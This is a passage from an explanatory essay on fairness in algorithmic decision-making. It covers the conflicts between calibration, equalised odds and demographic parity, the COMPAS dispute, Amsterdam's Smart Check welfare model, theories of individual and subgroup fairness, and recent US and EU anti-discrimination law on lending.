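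The four-level score is calibrated, so it must fail at least one balance condition, and it fails both. The average score for people who repay is 75% in Group A and 48% in Group B, while for people who default it is 37% and 22%. Creditworthy people in Group B are therefore rated as riskier on average than those in Group A, even though each score level corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

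Equal base rates make all three conditions achievable, but they don't guarantee them. A lender could always meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score would be useless for choosing between applicants. A more informative score may still fail to meet them, as in Hedden's example of two rooms with equal base rates and unequal error rates.

### How much does a little tolerance help?

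Few people would insist on exact equality, so it matters whether a lender could come close. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. How near they must be depends on how large a gap people will accept.

Suppose the base rates are 60% and 30% and the score stays calibrated, but the two groups' average scores may differ by up to five percentage points, both among repayers and among defaulters. By the equation for y, repayers in Group A must then average at least 93%. They average 75% under the four-level score, so a five-point tolerance helps this lender very little. It would help much more if the base rates were close. If Group B's base rate were 55%, both groups could have a true positive rate of 80% and a predictive value of 6/7, with false positive rates less than four points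 apart.

Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict, as the formula for approval rates showed. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented mortgage lender. It has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, 10% of whom would. The table shows three of the policies they consider.

| True positive rate, both groups | False positive rate, experienced / young | Share selected, experienced / young |
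|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

The policy in the top row satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but it selects no better than a lottery would. The policy in the middle row satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. The policy in the bottom row satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it selects young defaulters more than twice as often as experienced ones.

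Allowing a small gap in approval rates again helps only a little. If a regulator allowed a five-point gap in the original lending example, the earlier formula implies that a lender satisfying equalised odds could have a true positive rate at most about 17 points above its false positive rate. The original classifier's difference was 60 points in Group A and 40 in Group B.

Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, wrote partly with Dutch legal practice in mind. When an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks it to check whether each group's share of those selected matches its share of the population. This check is equivalent to demographic parity. Error rates don't appear in the institute's framework, so an organisation can pass the check while wrongly selecting people from one group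 much more often. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before relying on the check.

### What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica, like Long, counted a new arrest as the positive outcome, so the table describes each mistake in words.

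| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk rating, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk rating, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk rating | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

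ProPublica based its claim that COMPAS was biased on the gaps in the second and third rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and later renamed itself equivant, argued instead for predictive parity (equal positive predictive value). On that measure the groups were close, at 63% and 59%. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the difference in base rates and so led to false claims of bias. Other critics pointed out that the scores were calibrated, and Chouldechova confirmed that they approximately were.

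Across all defendants, COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 63% of those who were arrested again, and 61% of those with that rating were arrested again. If both percentages had been the same for each race, the identity implies that base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would have led to higher-risk ratings for 42% and 26%, respectively, of those who had no new arrest. The actual figures were 45% and 23%. With predictive values and detection rates held equal, the difference in base rates would therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica reported. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the gap. Chouldechova found substantial gaps even at the higher cut-off preferred by critics who thought ProPublica's was too low.

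Equal error rates would have had a drawback too. If COMPAS had made mistakes about black and white defendants at the same rates, about 70% of black defendants with a higher-risk rating would have had a new arrest, compared with 59% of white defendants. A judge would then have had a reason to take the same rating more seriously for a black defendant than for a white one.

Even an unavoidable gap in error rates can do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer sentence. If the rating added ten months, then at ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not have. The effect would reverse if the rating brought help, as in Long's example of cash payments. Chouldechova concludes that a score that meets a statistical criterion may still have unfair effects,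 depending on how a court uses it.

ProPublica also made a mistake in building its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds, but predictive values depend on the base rate. If the error rates stay the same, the identity implies that about 52% of all higher-risk ratings proved correct, instead of 61%.

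### Do moral readings resolve the conflict?

Several authors have looked for a moral disagreement behind the theorems. In their 2018 paper on the economists' formula, Heidari and colleagues trace the conflict to different views of accountability. Under equalised odds, people are accountable for their actual outcomes, while under equal predictive value they are accountable for their predicted risk. Nobody has to accept both views about the same decision, so a court that had settled which one applied would have no reason based on desert to regret violating the other fairness measure.

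Deciding what people are accountable for would resolve the conflict only if desert were the only reason to want either criterion. A judge may also want a rating to mean the same thing for everybody in order to act on it. If 70% of the defendants rated higher-risk in one group would reoffend and 59% in another, a judge who detains them all is applying different standards of danger to the two groups, whatever the defendants deserve.

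Arif Khan and colleagues distinguish two ideas of a fair contest. They connect calibration and predictive parity with rewarding qualifications that people already have, and equal error rates with estimating future performance fairly. They argue that the two ideas diverge when people have not had fair life chances, because an unequal past affects both people's qualifications and predictions about their future.

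The contrast between past and future doesn't fit the mathematics very well. Both criteria compare a prediction made from past records with a later outcome, and differ only in which of the two they hold fixed. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides used the same later arrests. Unfair life chances are also not enough to produce the conflict. The employer who perfectly identified trained workers satisfied both criteria despite unequal access to training. This reading is therefore largely a new name for the conflict, and is more useful for directing attention to why base rates differ.

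Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers examine a single decision and treat everything around it as fixed. Choosing predictive parity, as COMPAS's defenders did, treats risk as a neutral fact about individuals. Green considers balancing several criteria little better, because it still assumes that a court can only release or detain people. In his view, even a perfect risk assessment would leave the main injustice in place. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, it would rate 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants as high-risk. Green attributes the higher risk among black Americans to past and present discrimination, so detaining people for that risk would punish them for conditions that injustice had created.

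He proposes two kinds of reform, drawing on Fishkin, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow. The "relational response" reduces inequalities before the decision is made, and the "structural response" reduces the harm an unfavourable decision causes. In college admissions, the relational response would give black and white children more equal schooling, so that they differed less by the time they applied. The structural response would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that being rejected did less harm.

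Only the relational response could remove the mathematical conflict, because it aims to equalise base rates. That may take a generation, and courts have to decide cases in the meantime. The structural response leaves the conflict in place but reduces the harm of violating either criterion. If a high-risk rating led to a reminder about a court date instead of jail, unequal error rates would do much less damage. This won't work everywhere, since a hospital short of donor organs can't make being refused one harmless. Green argues that institutions often have more choices than the theorems cover, though he doesn't dispute the theorems themselves. His argument is convincing for pretrial detention, but an official who can't change the penalty or the schools still has to choose which gap to accept.

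### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make such a choice for Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and ran their tests on its own data. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to protect people from debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. It hoped to investigate fewer people and to find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

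The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so its label reflected what officials had considered worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
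|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant, so the model was harder on Dutch people by the measure closest to Northpointe's, but harder on non-Dutch people by the other three. The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of everyone in each group, because it wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the share of flags that were wrong was more about the model's efficiency than its effects on vulnerable people.

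The city's measure is different from the equal opportunity criterion. Not being investigated is the favourable outcome here, so the criterion would compare the rates of wrongful flags among people who did not need investigation, as in the bottom row. The city's measure multiplies that rate by the share of the group who did not need investigation, which the table implies was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for others. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to match the Dutch figure of 13.7% of the group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigation would still have had about a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

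In its first tests, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its human caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review story, reports that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

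To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

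However, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The theorems show that when base rates differ, a city can't close every gap at once with an imperfect model. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing a trade-off of this kind as mathematically guaranteed.

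In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed it. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but found the reversal harder to explain. The impossibility theorems don't explain it either, because the city was trying to satisfy only one fairness measure. The model met that measure in testing, but the correction didn't carry over to new applicants.

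The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considered this a way of avoiding the problem.

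In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. That system would also make mistakes, probably at different rates for different groups, but a wrongly flagged resident would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

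## Must fairness between groups conflict with fairness between individuals?

When the lender in the earlier example corrects its yes/no decisions to satisfy equalised odds, it withdraws each approved Group A applicant's loan with probability 11/31, or about 35%, while approved applicants in Group B always keep theirs. Two people with identical finances can therefore have different chances of getting a loan because of their group. The applicants the classifier approved in Group A are also safer on average, since 86% would repay, compared with 68% in Group B.

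Group fairness rules, such as equalised odds, compare rates between groups, while individual fairness compares the treatment of particular people. Researchers have proposed two main versions of individual fairness. One limits how differently a system may treat similar people, and the other forbids it to favour a worse candidate over a better one.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* with an advertising network in mind. The network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and a credit card company used these segments to decide which card to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues wanted to let the company pursue its own interests while guaranteeing that it treated similar visitors similarly.

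Their rule needs a measure of how far apart any two people are for the task at hand. Write d(x, y) for this distance, which runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. Write M(x) for the probabilities of the various outcomes for person x, and D for the difference between two sets of probabilities. The rule requires, for every pair of people, that

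D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes/no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If the distance between them is 0.1, those chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose the distances, which should be public and open to revision. The company can then solve a linear program to find the rule that suits it best within these limits.

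The corrected lender breaks the condition if the distance ignores group membership. Applicants with identical finances are then at distance 0, but their chances differ by 35 points.

A single threshold may also break the condition. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their chances of repaying, and the lender knows whether each applicant's chance is 90%, 60%, 30% or 10%. It approves everyone at 60% and nobody at 30%, so two people whose chances of repaying differ by 30 points have chances of approval that differ by 100 points. The table compares this threshold with the rule that makes the fewest mistakes while meeting the condition.

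| Chance of repaying | Approved under a single threshold | Approved under the individually fair rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistakes (of 200 decisions) | 42 | about 59 |

This leads to about as many mistakes as correcting the yes/no classifier for equalised odds. It also leaves creditworthy people with very different chances, 65% in Group A and 38% in Group B.

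A different distance would change the result. If the lender treated everyone above 50% as alike, everyone below 50% as alike, and the two sets as completely different, the single threshold would satisfy the condition with its original 42 mistakes. The condition gives no reason to prefer either distance.

Dwork and colleagues also worked out when their condition leads to demographic parity. They prove that the largest gap in approval rates the condition allows between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's, counting both how many people move and how far. In the lending example, with distance based on chances of repaying, it is 0.3, so approval rates can differ by as much as 30 points, the same as the difference between the groups' base rates. Individual fairness therefore ensures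 similar approval rates for similar groups, but it can let approval rates differ by as much as the groups do.

### Never favouring a worse candidate

*Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) avoids the need for a distance by comparing candidates' quality. Each day a lender sees one applicant from each of k groups and lends to one. It learns whether that person repays, but never learns whether the others would have. Quality could be the probability of repayment, and the facts in an application may predict it differently in different groups. For example, a college degree may be a strong sign of creditworthiness in general but a much weaker one in a group whose members rarely had the money to attend college.

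Write qᵢ for the true quality of the applicant from group i, and πᵢ for that applicant's chance of being chosen. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance, the following must hold on every day and for every pair of applicants:

πᵢ > πⱼ only if qᵢ > qⱼ.

A lender that knew everyone's quality could satisfy this by always choosing the best applicant. But lenders have to learn about quality from experience, and Joseph and colleagues want them to be fair while learning, because the people judged early matter as much as those judged later. Ordinary learning algorithms often choose the applicant whose quality might plausibly be highest. This favors applicants about whom there is little data, some of whom will be worse than those passed over.

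The fair algorithm begins with something close to a lottery, since equal chances favour nobody. As data accumulate, it estimates a range that probably contains each applicant's true quality. Suppose the ranges for four applicants are 70–90%, 60–75%, 50–65% and 20–40%. The first two overlap, so the lender can't be sure which applicant is better and must give them the same chance. The same is true of the second and third. The first applicant's range is entirely above the third's, but both must have the same chance as the second, so they must have the same chance as each other. The algorithm therefore chooses at random among the first three and excludes the fourth. Joseph and colleagues call this chaining. The chains become shorter as the ranges narrow.

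Regret measures what the lender loses through this caution, as the total difference in quality between the best applicants and those the lender chooses. The companion paper, *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), begins with a simple case in which everyone from the same group has the same unknown quality. With k groups, an ordinary algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to k before it can guarantee useful results, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. The paper proves that no fair algorithm can do better. Ignoring constants, 10 groups would require about 1,000 rounds instead of 10.

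When quality is a weighted sum of d features, regret over T rounds grows roughly as

d√(k³T),

so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. In harder cases the cost can be enormous. Suppose people repay only if they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and never having defaulted. A fair lender may then need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. In simulations with many similar groups, the chains became so long that the algorithm chose almost at random.

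### Is this Rawls's principle?

Joseph and colleagues quote Rawls's sentence about people with the same talent and willingness, and describe their rule as a mathematical formalisation of it. The rule does match the sentence in form, because it forbids favouring either of two people of equal quality and so requires that they have equal chances. This protects each person more strongly than the equal opportunity criterion, which concerns only the average treatment of qualified people in a group.

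But quality here means expected performance now, such as the chance of repaying a loan, whereas Rawls meant native talent. The employer in the earlier example satisfies the rule, because it hired every trained person and no untrained person, and so never favoured a worse candidate over a better one. Yet equally talented rich and poor people had an 80% and a 40% chance of the job, respectively. A rule that selectors must never prefer the less qualified is much closer to formal equality of opportunity. Joseph and colleagues support it with a passage from the 1971 Supreme Court decision *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had made job qualifications "the controlling factor".

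The rule goes slightly further if it allows features to mean different things in different groups. An employer can then recognise that a test underestimates some people, as Fishkin's formal-plus equality requires. This still doesn't help anyone who is less qualified because of a worse education.

Redefining quality as talent would leave the algorithm with nothing to learn from, because it improves by observing how the chosen people perform, and their performance depends on training as well as talent. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects more generally that quality and similarity are both contested ideas, and that papers on individual fairness tend to understate how hard both are to measure.

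### Binns: the conflict is between moral views

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness rest on the same principles. He imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who misses out on an interview then points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. The man seems to be invoking individual fairness against group fairness, but Binns thinks the real disagreement is about why men's and women's records differed.

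He illustrates this with college admissions. Suppose a college concludes that applicants from one group face more adversity, which lowers their SAT scores by 100 points on average. It could use a group rule and admit equal shares of each group. Or it could use individual fairness with an adjusted distance, so that a score of 1500 in the disadvantaged group counts as similar to 1600 in the other. If the college instead thinks the difference comes from people's own choices, it can again find a suitable rule of either kind.

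| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual rule | Group rule |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare unadjusted records | Calibration in each group |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust records for disadvantage, then compare | Demographic parity |

A conflict appears only when someone combines rules from different rows. Calibration and demographic parity can also conflict, although both are group rules. On this view, the man who lost his interview has a grievance only if he can show that the adjustment for women was mistaken.

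Binns also considers the idea that everyone deserves to be assessed as a unique individual, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. He points out that even an individually fair model doesn't do this, though the idea may seem to support individual fairness. The model still judges people by the records of others who shared their features, but sorts them into much finer groups. Someone who wants case-by-case judgement therefore has a reason not to use a model at all.

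*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* shows that the individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues is closely related mathematically to a group criterion called base rate tracking, which compares gaps in average scores with gaps in base rates. The lending example illustrates this, since the largest gap the condition allowed was equal to the gap in base rates. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues still see a formal difference between individual and group fairness. They argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. An applicant who can point to one similar person with a much better chance has such evidence, whereas a gap in true positive rates concerns a whole population.

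Binns is right that neither family belongs to one moral view. But his argument doesn't fully answer the objection of the applicant in Group A who loses a loan with probability 11/31. An adjusted distance could justify some preference for Group B if its members' records reflected past injustice. The corrected lender, however, favors Group B because its classifier is more accurate for Group A. If the classifier had been more accurate for Group B, the same procedure would have taken loans from approved applicants in Group B, however disadvantaged they were. So someone who believes society has treated Group B unjustly can still object to this correction.

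The adjustment can also be wrong for individuals even when it is right on average. A wealthy student in the disadvantaged group gets the same 100 points as a poor one. More detailed information about people's circumstances would reduce this problem. But most differences between groups probably have several causes, and Binns accepts that estimating how much each contributes is difficult and politically contentious.

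### Fleisher: similarity cannot define fairness

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness because it depends so heavily on who counts as similar. He considers two universities whose admissions systems both take race into account. One learns to prefer white applicants by imitating the admissions committee's past decisions. This preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. A designer could construct a distance that makes either system satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so we can't use the condition to tell them apart unless we already know which uses of race are fair.

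Learning the distance from human judgements would not necessarily help. Averaging many opinions removes most random mistakes, but not a prejudice that most judges share. Fleisher also thinks some moral values can't be measured on a common scale. If two options were exactly equal, slightly improving one would make it the better choice, but in some hard choices a slight improvement doesn't settle which is better. If similarity depends on such values, no single number can represent it.

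Even with a suitable distance measure, treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness. Fleisher gives the example of a college that rejects everyone, which treats all its applicants alike but gives capable students good reason to complain. A court could likewise raise every defendant's risk score by the same amount without justification. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) extends these examples to other ways to manipulate decisions while still treating similar people similarly.

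These cases show that individual fairness is not a complete definition of fairness, but they don't favour group fairness. A lender that refuses everyone also satisfies equalised odds and demographic parity, because its approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group. Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several, combined with group measures, which can reveal biases visible only in the aggregate.

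He has a separate objection to rules based on merit, such as that of Joseph and colleagues. Oppression affects who acquires merit, so a system that accurately rewards merit is likely to reproduce the effects of oppression. Rawls makes much the same objection to careers open to talents.

### Fairness across many subgroups

Some researchers have looked for rules between group and individual fairness, because group fairness guarantees individuals very little if the groups are large. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, describe a society with equal numbers of men and women, half of each blue and half green. A court could jail every innocent blue man and green woman, and no innocent green man or blue woman. Half of the innocent people of each colour and each sex would then go to jail, so the rates would match for colour and for sex, even though an innocent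 blue man would be certain to be jailed.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named the problem after the drawing of electoral districts for political advantage. Its solution is to check a very large collection of subgroups, including combinations such as blue men. For each subgroup g, the rule requires that

(share of people in g) × |rate in g − overall rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is the largest discrepancy allowed. Applied to innocent people in the example, the value is zero for men as a whole, but for blue men it is 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Multiplying by the subgroup's share makes the rule more lenient towards gaps in tiny subgroups, where chance can easily produce large differences.

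The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes/no characteristics already define more than 59,000 subgroups, and with many more characteristics an auditor can't check every subgroup. The 2017 paper proves that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a rule that predicts labels at least slightly better than chance. The two problems are related because belonging to a subgroup that is treated very differently from everyone else helps predict the decision. The learning problem is very hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often handle it well enough.

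Two programs correct a model through a game like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' training method. An auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner adjusts the model in response. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), tests have shown that such checks are needed, because common fairness methods often satisfy their constraints for each characteristic separately but leave substantial gaps for combinations of characteristics.

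Small subgroups also limit what an auditor can learn. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a subgroup's size and show when it has too few people to support a conclusion. Comparing subgroups still means comparing averages, however small the subgroups are. It gives a blue man a stronger guarantee than a rule about men in general does, but he could still be one of the few in his subgroup whom the system treats badly.

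### Averaging over a person's decisions

Kearns and colleagues give each person a separate guarantee by averaging over decisions instead of people. Someone who uses a website sees many targeted advertisements, and in cities such as New York a student applies to many public schools at once. Their rule concerns a person's individual error rate,

E(x) = average over tasks f of P(decision about x is wrong on f).

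Average individual fairness requires the error rate across the decisions about each person to be nearly the same for almost everyone. If a system makes 20 decisions about each person, for example, it might be wrong about each of them roughly four times. The same method can equalise false positive or false negative rates. During training, it gives more weight to people the system gets wrong too often. Kearns and colleagues prove that with enough people and tasks, the guarantee also extends to new people and new tasks drawn from the same populations.

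This rule needs neither protected groups nor a measure of similarity. But it counts all mistakes of the same kind equally, so it might be satisfied even if one person is wrongly shown an irrelevant advertisement and another is wrongly refused a school place. It can't help much with mortgages, because most people apply for one only a few times. A system could also satisfy it by guessing at random on every task, which would give everyone an error rate of 50%. Like equalised odds, the rule therefore has to be combined with a demand for accuracy.

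### What Rawls leaves open about preferential treatment

Dwork and colleagues accept that individual fairness sometimes needs to give way to group fairness. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 customers belong to a minority, and 90 of the minority and 90 of the others have low credit scores. If the lender wanted to get rid of minority customers, it could show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. It would treat similar people identically, yet drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

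Dwork and colleagues call their remedy fair affirmative action. It requires demographic parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups. It matches members of the minority to members of the majority, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible, then treats the minority members like the people they are matched to. Within each group, similar people must still receive similar treatment, so the lender can't fill its quota with the wrong people. Dwork and colleagues also mention an alternative that adjusts the distances so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. They suggest this because unequal access to resources may have left people's potential undeveloped. This adjustment resembles Roemer's comparison of ranks.

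Rawls's theory doesn't settle whether such preferences are just. He worked out his principles for a society whose members generally comply with them, and wrote little about how to repair the effects of past injustice. Samuel Freeman reports that Rawls did not regard preferential treatment as part of FEO but said in lectures that it might be a proper temporary remedy for past discrimination.

Fair equality of opportunity (FEO) gives some support to both sides. Suppose a college has to choose between a black applicant who scored 1250 and a white applicant who scored 1400, a pair that Fleisher's second university treats as similar. If the test understates the black applicant's qualifications, adding points makes her score more accurate, and even formal equality can allow that. If she is less well prepared because her schools were worse, admitting her brings her prospects closer to those of equally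 talented people, as FEO requires. But it also means passing over someone who is better prepared now, which conflicts with formal equality, and FEO is supposed to add to formal equality, not replace it.

Rawls allows unequal opportunities when they enlarge the opportunities of people who have fewer. This exception might justify preferential treatment, if it does help those people. Preferences that mainly benefit wealthy members of a minority would be harder to justify under a principle about class. His theory gives reasons to consider preferential treatment, but no method for deciding how large a preference should be or when it should end.

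### American law on different thresholds

In the United States, a lender that sets different thresholds for different races faces a legal problem as well as a philosophical one. The law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification). Using group-specific thresholds to equalise error rates may reduce disparate impact while committing disparate treatment.

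The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and that it had no such evidence.

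The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds that include race and sex, and Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars lenders from considering these characteristics. Outside mortgages, lenders usually may not ask about an applicant's race, so those who want to check their error rates often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The 2016 post-processing method would need the applicant's race for every decision. Training a single model that applies the same rule to everyone is legally safer, though a lender that chose the model for racial reasons could still face a challenge.

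Disparate impact law doesn't require equal error rates either. A traditional rule of thumb in employment cases is to check whether one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. In the lending example, Group B's approval rate is 22% and Group A's is 56%, a ratio of about 39%. Correcting the decisions for equalised odds raises the ratio only to about 68%. A company that followed this procedure in hiring could therefore treat people differently by race and still fail the four-fifths test for disparate impact.

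The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review existing regulations. The order uses "equality of opportunity" to mean something close to formal equality, in contrast to equal outcomes. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined other agencies in ending enforcement of disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

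An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact cases in both areas. The rule is less secure in credit law, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact and lenders have relied on Regulation B for it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to remove disparate impact from the regulation, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders may offer loans to disadvantaged groups.

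*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the bureau then eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued over the change. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit.

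Special purpose programmes had been the clearest legal way for a lender to give a disadvantaged group better access to credit. The 1974 act still provides for them, but the government has withdrawn much of its encouragement. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported in June that the bureau had rescinded its 2020 guidance on setting up such programmes. The bureau called the guidance "now outdated" after its own rule change, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer the programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

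An American lender in late 2026 therefore faces less risk from federal regulators if its approvals are unequal, but setting different thresholds by race to equalise them is as risky as before. The lender can still use the equal opportunity criterion to look for problems, such as a label or feature that works badly for one group, and then fix them for everyone.

### European law on sensitive data

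European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Refusing someone a loan because their racial group faces a higher threshold would normally be direct discrimination, which accurate predictions don't excuse. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. EU countries may adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but this doesn't give private lenders general permission to set different thresholds by race.

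Developers may lack the data they need to tell whether a system is biased, because European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must then protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

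In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

The provision suits methods that use group membership during training and then discard it, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues. It suits group-specific thresholds poorly, because a lender would have to know each new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used the system. The provision also allows data to be processed to correct bias without permitting discrimination in the resulting decisions. A European developer may be able to measure the gap between Groups A and B more easily than an American one, but would still need a separate legal basis for treating their members differently.

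## Do fair single decisions add up to fair opportunity over a life?

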